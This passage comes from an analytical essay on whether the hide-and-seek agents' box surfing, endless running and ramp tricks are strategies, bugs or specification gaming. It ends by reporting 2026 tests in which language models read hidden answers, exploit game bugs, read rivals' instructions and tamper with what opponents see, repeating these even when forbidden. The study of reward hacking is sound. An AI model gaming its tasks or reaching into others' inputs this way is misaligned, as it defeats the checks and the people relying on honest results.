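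The revised paper of February 2020 contains both descriptions, but the conflict is older. OpenAI's post announcing the work in September 2019 listed surfing as one of six strategies and again among the "surprising behaviors", which it introduced with a warning that agents often exploit an environment or its physics engine "in an unintended way". One launch-day message, reproduced by The Sociable, described breaking the simulated physics as the culmination of the six strategies. The first four stages break no physics, so OpenAI must have meant surfing, unless it was also thinking of the ramp tricks, which are not among the six.

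The video captions reproduced by Packt Hub call both ramp tricks "exploitation", but the caption for box surfing contains no such criticism.

Baker and colleagues also describe running away with a box in two ways. They call it a "less sophisticated" strategy in some of the simplified games without walls, where hiders carried a box around as a moving shield, but unwanted when a hider does much the same thing and leaves the play area.

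These descriptions don't necessarily contradict each other. Surfing can be a strategy for the seekers and a flaw to the designers, just as wasting time can be a strategy for a football team that is ahead and something the rule-makers may want to stop. But ramp removal would then be a strategy too, since hiders learned it for the same reason seekers learned to surf, which is that it earned them reward. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why the ramp tricks were called only bugs.

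Journalists classified the tricks in their own ways. The World Economic Forum's article describes surfing as exploiting "an unintended feature of the game world", while Benson includes surfing in the main story and reserves the word "glitches" for tricks like ramp removal. Doyle (2019), in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, jokingly sorts the behaviours into genius and madness. Doyle calls surfing genius and endless running madness, and calls ramp removal first madness and then genius in the same sentence. Doyle also writes that seekers launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp "at a right angle", but OpenAI's phrase was "the right angle", meaning a suitable one.

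### Possible ways to draw the line

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule for telling a strategy from a bug. Baker and colleagues come closest in the paper's abstract, where they write that each of the six phases "creates a new pressure for the opposing team to adapt". Surfing fits that description well, but surf defence, the last phase, fits it poorly because the researchers report no response to it from the seekers.

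A useful comparison is the trap that hiders built in OpenAI's food protection game, where they pushed the immobilised seekers into a corner and boxed them in. OpenAI had not intended this either, but reported it as something the agents had learned and never removed it. A criterion that matched OpenAI's decisions would therefore put surfing and trapping on one side, and endless running and the two ramp tricks on the other. None of the five obvious candidates does so:

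| Behaviour | Did it surprise the team? | Could it happen with real objects? | Does it need a simulation error? | Can opponents respond? | Does new behaviour follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trapping the seekers | Yes | Yes | No | No | None reported |
| Endless running | Yes | Yes | No | With difficulty | Probably not |
| Ramp removal | Yes | No | Probably | No | Probably not |
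| Ramp launching | Yes | Partly | Perhaps | Probably | Unknown |

### Surprise

All five behaviours surprised the team. Baker named box surfing as probably the biggest surprise of the project, so if being surprising made a behaviour a bug, surfing would have been the first to be called one. But Baker also told Quanta Magazine that "it was exciting when it did" happen.

Surprise also fades with repetition. The paper bases its account of the main game on three independent runs, and unless all three reached stage 5 at about the same time, the researchers knew what to expect in the later ones. If the label depended on surprise, surfing could be a bug in one run and a strategy in the next, even though the seekers did the same thing in both.

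In board games, a surprising move is often a sign of good play. Quanta gives the example of shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess, in which human players usually avoid moving their king to the middle of the board. An AI system moved its king there and beat human competitors. Nobody could call this a fault in the game, because the rules of shogi specify every legal move.

OpenAI's researchers had no rule book that said which moves were legitimate. They wrote a program and learned some of what it allowed by watching the agents play. When an agent did something unexpected, the researchers might have overlooked a good option, or the program might have permitted something they would have banned if they had thought of it. Either would have surprised them, so they could not use surprise alone to distinguish a strategy from a bug.

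### Physical realism

Endless running is the most realistic of the four tricks, since a child could leave a playground with a large cardboard box and keep it between themselves and whoever was chasing them. OpenAI penalised endless running but left box surfing in the environment, though no person could do it. Trapping the seekers is also realistic, at least if they are as passive as the immobilised agents were.

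One reader quoted by Packt Hub hoped to see physical robots play the game. Robots could build shelters, climb ramps and perhaps corner each other, but a wheeled robot could not move a box while standing on it, just as a person cannot drag a crate they are standing on.

Whether box surfing is realistic depends on what kind of body the agents are supposed to have. A robot with a propeller could surf by pushing against the air. OpenAI's agents can push themselves along in mid-air, so they are more like hovering drones than walkers. Surfing looks impossible mainly because their cartoon faces and the name of the game suggest children.

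Quanta's article says that the simulator prevented "real-world impossibilities", such as agents walking through walls. It also reports that the researchers saw the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system could discover new tasks in a setting with real-world rules. The shelters and the ordinary use of ramps support that claim, but box surfing, the most unexpected of the six strategies, supports only the part about discovering new tasks.

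A thought experiment helps to show why surfing still looks like a strategy. Suppose the boxes were trolleys on wheels, locking a trolley put its brakes on, and agents could no longer push themselves through the air. A seeker could drag a trolley to a locked ramp, run up the ramp, jump across and roll to the shelter. If the seeker and the trolley had the same mass and the seeker landed at 3 m/s, the two would move off together at 1.5 m/s. With a rolling resistance of 0.01, they would travel

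$$\frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 0.01 \times 9.81} \approx 11.5\ \text{m}$$

before stopping, which is well over half the width of the play area. On a sliding box with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the same jump would carry them only about 38 centimetres.

Probably nobody would call the trolley ride a bug. The plan is the same as in box surfing. The ramp can't be moved to the shelter, so the seeker uses it to climb onto something that can. Hiders could also stop it the same way, by locking the trolleys. Only the source of the movement is different. Synced's article describes the seekers as using "momentum" to surf, which is how the ride would work on a trolley, but in OpenAI's game they have to keep pushing.

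Surfing is easy to admire for its plan, which a viewer can follow without knowing where the force comes from. That may well have influenced how people described surfing, but realism can't explain why OpenAI kept it and penalised running away.

### Rules and errors

A more promising distinction is between behaviour that follows from the designers' rules and behaviour that depends on a calculation error. Box surfing follows from the rules for pushing and grabbing, and trapping works because the designers immobilised the seekers but still allowed them to be pushed. Ramp removal probably requires an error in the collision calculation. Synced's article makes a similar distinction, attributing the disappearing ramps to "bugs in the contact physics" and discussing the hiders' escapes separately.

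Following from the rules isn't enough to make a behavior a strategy, because endless running also followed from them and OpenAI still stopped it. The physics engine moved the hider and its box correctly, and the program awarded exactly the reward its designers had specified, but they had failed to specify a boundary.

The distinction predicts what kind of repair OpenAI attempted. OpenAI added walls and changed the reward to stop endless running, and tried to fix the physics to stop ramp removal.

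It is also hard to say what counts as an error. One test is to imagine the simulation with ever shorter physics steps and stiffer contacts, so that solid objects behave more like real ones. Seekers would still surf, because surfing depends on the push and the grab rather than on a faulty collision. A ramp pushed into a wall would stop there instead of passing through it. A launched seeker would still gain speed from running up the ramp, but would lose any extra throw that came from sinking into it.

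Shorter steps alone would not be enough, because MuJoCo's developers deliberately made its contacts soft. Like box surfing, a ramp ending up deep inside a wall therefore results partly from a rule that someone wrote.

OpenAI wrote the rule behind surfing, and MuJoCo's developers wrote the rule behind soft contacts. That difference is a weak reason to call one trick a strategy and the other a bug, especially since OpenAI probably didn't think through the consequences of either rule. It presumably let agents push themselves anywhere because that was simple to program, not because it wanted them to steer through the air.

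### Whether opponents can respond

Players tend to find a trick unfair if they can't counter it. Hiders can stop surfing by locking the spare boxes, although a lone hider often runs out of time. Seekers can't stop hiders from removing both ramps during the preparation phase because they can't move yet, and they can't reach the ramps afterwards. Seekers can chase a hider that runs away, but it has a head start of 96 time steps.

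So far this matches what OpenAI did. But seekers can't respond to the trap in the food protection game either, and OpenAI didn't change that game to prevent it.

Launching is a problem for this criterion in the opposite direction, because hiders probably could defend against it. In the earlier example, a seeker that gains speed only from running up the slope leaves the top at 4.7 m/s horizontally and 2.7 m/s upwards. It falls back to the height of the ramp after about 0.55 seconds. Since it can keep pushing with 12 newtons in mid-air, it covers

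$$4.7 \times 0.55 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 \times 0.55^2 \approx 4.4\ \text{m}$$

in that time. If it also gets the extra throw from a deep overlap, it could travel more than 9 metres, or half the width of the play area. Hiders might then have to do more than lock the ramps at the edge. They could, for example, lock each ramp with its low end against a wall, so that a seeker couldn't get a run at it. This would need only the actions they already have, yet OpenAI called launching exploitation.

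OpenAI counts surf defence as the sixth strategy, even though no seeker has yet found a way to counter it. This makes it an even clearer counterexample to the idea that a trick is a bug whenever opponents have no reply.

### Whether the game keeps producing new behaviour

The experiment was meant to test whether competition would keep leading agents to new strategies. Surfing was a success by that standard because hiders responded with surf defence. Endless running and reliable ramp removal threatened the experiment because either would have cut the sequence of strategies short.

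This best explains what OpenAI did in the main game, and another thought experiment supports it. Suppose the outer wall had an open door. A hider drags a ramp outside, comes back in, blocks the doorway with a box and locks the box. No object passes through anything solid, and the hider uses only ordinary actions, but the seekers still lose the ramp, as they would if the hider had pushed it through the wall.

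Carrying a ramp out through a door does not seem to be a bug in the physics. In the quadrant game, hiders do almost the same thing in the other direction when they take a ramp through a doorway into their room and block the way in, which Baker and colleagues count as ramp defence. However, the quadrant game also penalises taking objects outside the environment. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the penalty applies however the object leaves, so a hider that carried the ramp out through a door would incur it too.

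If the designers had found hiders using such a door, they would probably have closed it. Repairing the collision physics would not have helped. This suggests that they cared at least as much about the effect on the game as about how the agents achieved it. But they never explained why they penalised removing objects, and they may just have wanted to keep everything inside the simulated space.

The trolley and the door each replace an impossible method with an ordinary one without changing the effect on the game. The designers would still have good reason to keep the trolley, because riding it would lead to new strategies, and to remove the door, because it would end the sequence.

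But this criterion does not explain all of OpenAI's decisions. The trap in the food protection game led to no reported response from the seekers and replaced the large fort the designers had hoped to see, yet OpenAI left it alone. Perhaps that mattered less because the food game was a side experiment and a surprising result was still worth reporting.

Launching doesn't clearly count as either a strategy or a bug. A seeker that could fly from a locked ramp into a shelter would have no need to surf, so launching might have prevented stages 5 and 6. It might also have led hiders to place ramps in a new way, and seekers to respond in turn. OpenAI doesn't report letting the agents keep playing to find out.

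Nobody could have applied this test when surfing first appeared, because the hiders needed roughly 20 more hours of training to develop surf defence. Until then, surfing might have been the last strategy to emerge. Endless running might also have led to a new strategy if the researchers had left it in the environment for longer. It still seems unlikely to have led to shelters, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hiders had time to respond to surfing.

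OpenAI also had something to gain from keeping box surfing. Without it there would have been no surf defence, and the paper's abstract would have reported four strategies instead of six. According to Doyle, the researchers had expected four. The finding that competition exceeded its designers' expectations therefore depends on a behaviour that the same paper calls unwanted.

### Timing and cost

Surfing may have survived for the more mundane reason that it appeared very late in training, so a fix would have been slow to check. At the pace of the timed run, the researchers would have had to wait about 98 hours to see whether seekers found another way to surf. Fixes for the other tricks could have been checked sooner, because hiders have a reason to remove ramps once seekers start using them, after about 26 hours, and can run away as early as the first episode.

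Synced reports that training a single run as far as surf defence took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs, or 336,000 CPU-hours at three and a half days. OpenAI's episode counts imply a somewhat longer time of nearly five days.

Cost may have made the researchers more willing to accept surfing once they had seen it, but it probably wasn't the only reason. They reported surfing in three runs of the main game and in two simplified versions. Unless they started all of those before anyone noticed surfing, they passed up several chances to change the rule.

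### What the researchers and their critics made of it

Doyle reports that Baker, in an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, warned that the unexpected behaviours could become a safety problem in more complex environments. But Baker's "hopeful takeaway" was that agents able to surprise their designers might one day solve problems that people can't imagine how to solve.

Engadget reports the same hope right after describing how hiders shoved ramps through walls, which makes it sound as though Baker was praising the glitch. The fuller version in Benson's article shows that he was talking about agents in "a much more complex world that more clearly resembles our own". A discovery made there would have a better chance of working in reality. Surfing and ramp removal would not be possible in such a world unless its designers repeated the same mistakes.

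Baker's hope is therefore compatible with the paper's call for environments without unwanted behaviours. Anyone who wants to use what agents discover needs a simulation that doesn't reward physically impossible solutions. Otherwise, agents may find one of those first and have no reason to look for a real one. For example, a hider that can throw ramps through a wall gains little from learning where to lock them.

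Designers don't know in advance which surprises they will want to keep. If OpenAI had let agents push themselves only while touching the floor, box surfing would never have emerged. In the method Wu described, researchers avoid this problem by watching the agents and then fixing what looks wrong. But they catch only what they happen to see, and they still have to decide what looks wrong.

Computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski thought the project added little to earlier work on video games and told Quanta he was "rather skeptical about its usefulness". Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, thought hide-and-seek was different because the agents had room to grow and learned to make their own tools instead of just learning to win.

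Surfing is some of the best evidence for Mordatch's side, since the agents combined a box and a ramp in a way nobody had planned. But more room to grow isn't always better if it includes flaws in the simulation. Surfing also does little to resolve Jaśkowski's doubts about usefulness, because it can't work outside the simulator.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta whether work like this aims to reproduce the way evolution fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve an unfamiliar problem on the spot.

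Box surfing looks much more like adaptation to a niche, because it exploits a kind of movement specific to this simulated world. The seekers' slow learning also suggests this. After the hiders began locking the ramps, seekers often had a climbable ramp and a loose box in the same arena. A person who knew that agents could push themselves in mid-air might work out the rest within a few games, but the seekers took about 270 million episodes.

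## Whether the tricks are specification gaming

When Baker and colleagues called box surfing and similar tricks unwanted, they cited two earlier works on AI systems that earn high scores in ways their designers did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, mostly interchangeably. Endless running and ramp removal are fairly clear cases. Box surfing is harder to classify because a surfing seeker finds a hider and keeps it in view, which is what its reward was meant to encourage.

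### Three informal definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises an objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more mess to clean if it is rewarded for cleaning up.

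The flaw can lie in the objective or in the program that implements it. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a programming error in its reward function. To the agent, the error is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works", so exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other.

The other work, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 anecdotes about programs that evolve designs by copying, varying and selecting them. A fitness function scores each design, much as a reward scores an agent's play. Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four rough groups, three of which are relevant to hide-and-seek:

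- **Misspecified fitness functions.** The researchers asked for something other than what they thought they were asking for. Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motion. The creatures grew tall and fell over.
- **Unintended debugging.** Evolution exploits an error in software or hardware that nobody knew about.
- **Exceeded expectations.** Evolution finds a solution beyond what the researchers thought it would produce.

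Endless running belongs in the first group, since OpenAI had not asked the hiders to stay in the arena. The ramp tricks resemble cases in the second group. In one simulator, soft-bodied creatures evolved to have only a few cells because the program used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them out sent the creatures drifting across the floor. A ramp may throw a seeker upward in the same way, so the earlier explanation for ramp launching at least has a precedent.

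Box surfing could go in either of the last two groups. It exceeded the expectations of OpenAI's researchers, who thought ramp defence would be the last strategy, and it also relies on physically unrealistic movement.

The definition of specification gaming that is now most often quoted appeared seven months after OpenAI published its experiment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the post's main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

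Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at the opposite end of a spectrum from Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 astonished experts, but it helped AlphaGo win, which was the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to tell undesirable surprises from desirable ones.

### Hide-and-seek on the public list of examples

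Victoria Krakovna maintains a public list of specification gaming examples. In the post introducing it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she calls the category somewhat vague and reserves it for behaviour that is clearly a hack.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, in a copy from April 2024, includes an entry on hide-and-seek and credits the writer Gwern Branwen as its source. The entry describes the tricks as "various ways to exploit the physics simulator", then gives OpenAI's captions for box surfing, endless running and both ramp tricks. OpenAI had presented these as surprising behaviours, so the label "specification gaming" came from the people who compiled the list.

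The introduction's description does not fit all four tricks. A hider that runs away exploits a missing boundary, and the physics engine moves it correctly. Box surfing exploits OpenAI's own rule for how agents push themselves.

Other entries are debatable too. In a football simulation, a player facing only the goalkeeper kicks the ball out of play. The goalkeeper has to throw it back in, which leaves the player a clear shot at goal. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent makes a key reappear, but according to a note, this may be an intended feature. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition.

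*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, also counts "surfing" on boxes as specification gaming. It gives surfing as an example of simulated robots exploiting bugs to move in physically impossible ways. The movement is impossible for a walker, but it does not require a bug. Surfing also does not fit the brief's description of gaming as using techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted", because a surfing seeker is crossing the arena to look for a hider.

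### The argument that surfing is not gaming

The case for acquitting the seekers has three premises:

1. Specification gaming means earning reward without achieving the intended outcome.
2. Seekers earn reward for keeping hiders in view.
3. A surfing seeker really does keep hiders in view.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that surfing is not gaming.

The third premise is well supported. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that a human judge thought it had succeeded. A surfing seeker, by contrast, doesn't deceive anyone, because the game checks for a clear line between seeker and hider, and a seeker on top of a box often has one.

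The second premise is also true, although a seeker earns the same reward when only its teammate can see a hider.

The first premise is closer to Krakovna and colleagues' definition than to common usage. Their list includes Eurisko, a program that won a tournament of fleet battles two years in a row by building huge numbers of stationary, defenceless ships. Eurisko was supposed to win, but they objected to it winning by exploiting loopholes in the rules.

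Some tasks require following rules as well as reaching a goal. Someone who gets all the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to the right peg by placing a larger disk on a smaller one hasn't solved the puzzle, because the rules forbid that move. Box surfing would fail in the same way if it broke a rule of hide-and-seek, but the only rules were those in the program, which allowed surfing.

A bigger problem with the argument is that none of the tricks would count as specification gaming. A hider that has run far away behind a box really is hidden. Hiders that have thrown both ramps out of the arena really are safer in their shelter, and a seeker that launches itself over a wall really can see what is behind it. Nobody has reported a case in which the game rewarded hiders for being hidden when they were in plain view, or rewarded seekers for a sighting that never happened.

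The argument that none of the tricks is specification gaming has an unstated fourth premise, which is that OpenAI wanted only what it rewarded, hiders that stay hidden and seekers that find them. This is false for endless running, since OpenAI added walls and a penalty to stop hiders from running away, even though they were earning their reward by staying hidden. It could be false for surfing as well.

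### Objection one: the world is part of the specification

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. On this view, the code for pushing, grabbing and locking was part of OpenAI's specification of hide-and-seek, so the specification could be wrong even if the reward were perfect.

They give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They blame the designers' false assumptions about the simulated physics more than the bug itself. Such assumptions often involve details that no one thought to consider.

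Agents can push themselves along without touching the floor, even on top of a box, so OpenAI's researchers were also wrong to assume that a ramp locked at the edge of the play area was useless to the seekers. An agent that had to walk could not move this way, and the designers probably did not picture it.

This objection shows that surfing could be gaming even though the seekers earned their reward by finding hiders. But a false assumption isn't enough to make it gaming, since Go experts also had false assumptions about Move 37. A robot that slides along the ground has failed because its designers wanted it to walk. The seekers are spheres that slide from the first episode, and nobody was trying to teach them to walk.

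It is also unclear which result the designers would have preferred. In the block-stacking task, only a red block on top of a blue one counts as success. In hide-and-seek, one team's success is the other's failure, and OpenAI had no reason to care which team won. A seeker that unexpectedly gets into a shelter has beaten the hiders' defenses, but this isn't necessarily a result OpenAI didn't want.

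The designers may have wanted a certain kind of game. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted that agents would hide, chase and build forts. Endless running and reliable ramp removal would have cut that game short, while surfing prolonged it. The first objection is therefore strong against those two tricks but much weaker against surfing.

### Objection two: OpenAI wanted skills

OpenAI used hide-and-seek to study how agents could learn complex behaviour, not because it needed agents that were good at the game. Baker and colleagues open their paper with the challenge of creating agents that can solve "complex human-relevant tasks", and present their results as a proof of concept that competition can lead to such behaviour. They also suggest that training took so long because the rewards are "not directly aligned with the resulting behavior".

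Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In hide-and-seek, the ideal specification was a set of skills that people would recognise as useful, the design specification was a reward for hiding and seeking in a simulated arena, and the revealed specification included box surfing.

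Surfing partly meets that ideal. The plan would work with a trolley, but propelling a box from on top is useless outside the simulation. If a company trained warehouse robots this way and they tried to surf on crates, the company could reasonably say the training had gone wrong.

The second objection counts too much behavior as gaming. In the first stage of training, seekers earn reward by chasing hiders and never touch a box. They show no skill with tools, yet nobody would accuse them of gaming the specification. A reward for stacking blocks is meant as a proxy for that skill, but OpenAI never meant its reward as a proxy for tool use. It hoped that tool use would appear as a by-product, so a failure to appear makes the experiment disappointing but doesn't mean that the agents gamed the specification.

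In the food protection game, the designers had hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner instead. This protected the food, which is what the hiders were rewarded for, and Baker and colleagues welcomed it as further evidence of complex behaviour. Whether the hiders achieved "the intended outcome" depends on whether that outcome was a fort, protected food or complex behaviour.

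Krakovna and colleagues write that when the aim is to find out how capable a learning algorithm is, a loophole doesn't matter, and exploiting one is even a good sign. It becomes a problem when somebody wants the task done. OpenAI's experiment was mostly a test of what the algorithm could learn, though OpenAI also hoped for human-relevant skills, which is closer to wanting a task done.

### How the verdict changes from trick to trick

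If all OpenAI wanted was good hiding and seeking, none of the tricks is specification gaming. Under the two broader readings, the verdicts differ:

| Trick | If OpenAI wanted the kind of game it had pictured | If OpenAI wanted skills that work in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Doubtful: the movement was unforeseen, but the game went on | Partly gaming: the plan is useful and the ride is not |
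| Endless running | Gaming | Doubtful: carrying cover is useful, but it replaces building |
| Ramp removal | Gaming | Gaming |
| Ramp launching | Probably gaming | Partly gaming: the run-up is realistic, but any throw from a collision error is not |
| Trapping the seekers | Gaming: the hiders built no large fort | Not gaming |

Ramp removal is the clearest case, since it counts as gaming in both columns. Endless running is nearly as clear, because OpenAI responded by changing the reward, which is the natural fix for a misspecified objective.

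Box surfing is an exploit, because it earns reward through a property of the simulated world that nobody intended. The case for also calling it specification gaming rests mainly on one sentence where Baker and colleagues describe it as unwanted. That sentence deserves some weight, since they knew best what they wanted. But they left the rule that allowed surfing in place and counted surfing among their results, so it is hard to argue that the agents failed to achieve the intended outcome.

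### A formal test, and why it is hard to apply

A mathematical definition might seem to offer a way out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace the designers' intentions with a second reward function. The "true" reward measures what the designers want, and the "proxy" is what the agent trains on. Let *J* be the total reward that a policy can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

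$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner when clean. Suppose the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth 2 points to the owner but earns the robot nothing, while cleaning just the attic is worth 1 point to the owner and earns the robot 1. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the robot's reward and leaves the owner worse off, so the rewards are hackable. If the robot earned a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no switch could do both.

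The definition assumes that the environment stays the same. A house does, but a seeker's environment includes the hiders, who keep learning. Against hiders who leave a box unlocked, a seeker that patrols the floor might score −144 and one that tries to surf −24, as in the earlier example. If the hiders instead lock every box but sometimes leave a gap in the shelter, a patrolling seeker that sees a hider for 20 steps scores −104, while one that wastes time tugging at locked boxes and sees a hider for only 5 steps scores −134. Switching to surfing therefore raises the proxy early in training but lowers it later.

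Treating both teams as a single player with one combined policy would make the environment fixed again. But one team's gain is the other's loss, so apart from the boundary penalty the combined score is always zero. Since a constant score cannot rise, it would be unhackable under the definition, no matter what the designers wanted.

The definition also requires a true reward, which OpenAI never wrote down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this for simpler environments. Each has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended.

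Such a function is hard to write for surfing. Suppose it counted the steps on which a seeker has a hider in view, except when the seeker is on a moving box. A seeker that looks over the wall from its box for 10 steps and then spends 50 inside the shelter would lose credit for the 10, but would still score far higher than a seeker stuck outside. To mark surfing as a failure, the function would have to penalise the way the seeker got in. Whoever wrote it would then have decided in advance that surfing is unwanted, which is what the test was supposed to settle.

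OpenAI's closest measure of human-relevant skill was its set of five tests for trained agents, and their results conflict. Agents from later stages were better at locking a box and finding their way back. In another test, an agent watches six boxes disappear behind a wall to its left or right and has to predict how many went each way. Agents from the first stage did extremely well at this, far better than those from any later stage. Further training therefore helped if the first test is treated as the true reward and did harm if the second is, though the harm probably didn't come from agents learning to box surf.

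*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), that avoids some of these difficulties. It starts with a reference policy and a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For surfing, the natural reference would be a seeker from stage 4, just before the trick appeared. If the true reward were variety of tool use, surfing would improve on that seeker and so would not be evidence of hacking. But somebody would still have to choose the true reward, and the best policy for a seeker still depends on the hiders.

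Even with a fixed environment and an agreed true reward, Skalse and colleagues' test would nearly always find a pair of reward functions hackable. They prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. They add that hackable rewards don't guarantee that any hacking will occur. The proof covers only environments with a finite number of states, and a simulation with continuous positions has infinitely many, but the definition would be no better at distinguishing cases there. It also applies to a pair of reward functions, whereas the dispute over surfing is about one behaviour.

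### Measuring exploits in current AI agents

The argument over names has continued with newer systems. After OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word for them.

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by deciding beforehand what will count as an exploit. Amodei and colleagues suggested this in 2016 and called it "trip wires". Designers deliberately leave a weakness that an agent could use but shouldn't, then watch whether it does.

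Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, apply a similar idea to language models playing text games. Their test suite, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, has 13 games for one player and 8 for two. In each game, the model can also access a simulated file system where the researchers have planted something to exploit, such as a file with the answer or source code with a mistake in it. In their version of the word game Wordle, the program accepts guesses that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. In the two-player games, a model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. A program records each use of an exploit, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour afterwards.

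Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, each in five runs of three consecutive games per environment. The rates below are the share of runs in which a model used the exploit at least once:

| Planted exploit | Games | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the hidden answer | 13 | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Using a bug in the game | 5 | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0–60% |
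| Changing what the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The rate averaged 17.2% across the four kinds of exploit, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind poorly predicted its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs less than any other model, but was by far the most likely to tamper with what its opponent saw. Models from the same company also differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer, while the company's older o3 did so in 29.1% of runs.

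In further experiments with smaller groups of models, exploits generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding exploits made them less common but did not eliminate them. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that an agent that finds an easy source of reward would not be inclined to stop, and the seekers in hide-and-seek likewise kept box surfing until the hiders took away their boxes.

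These games are easier to judge than hide-and-seek because they have rules apart from the program. The model's instructions explain how Wordle works, so when the code accepts a three-letter guess, it clearly departs from those rules. OpenAI's agents received no rules apart from the program, so for them the game was whatever the program permitted.

The standard instructions still leave some ambiguity, because they tell a model to follow the rules of the game but do not forbid it to open other files. The program counts any opening of the answer file as an exploit, though Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open it out of curiosity, or trigger a bug without understanding it. They think most of the exploits are deliberate, because models repeat them and sometimes acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. The method also finds only exploits that its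 designers planted, so it could not have found box surfing, which OpenAI did not know its environment allowed.
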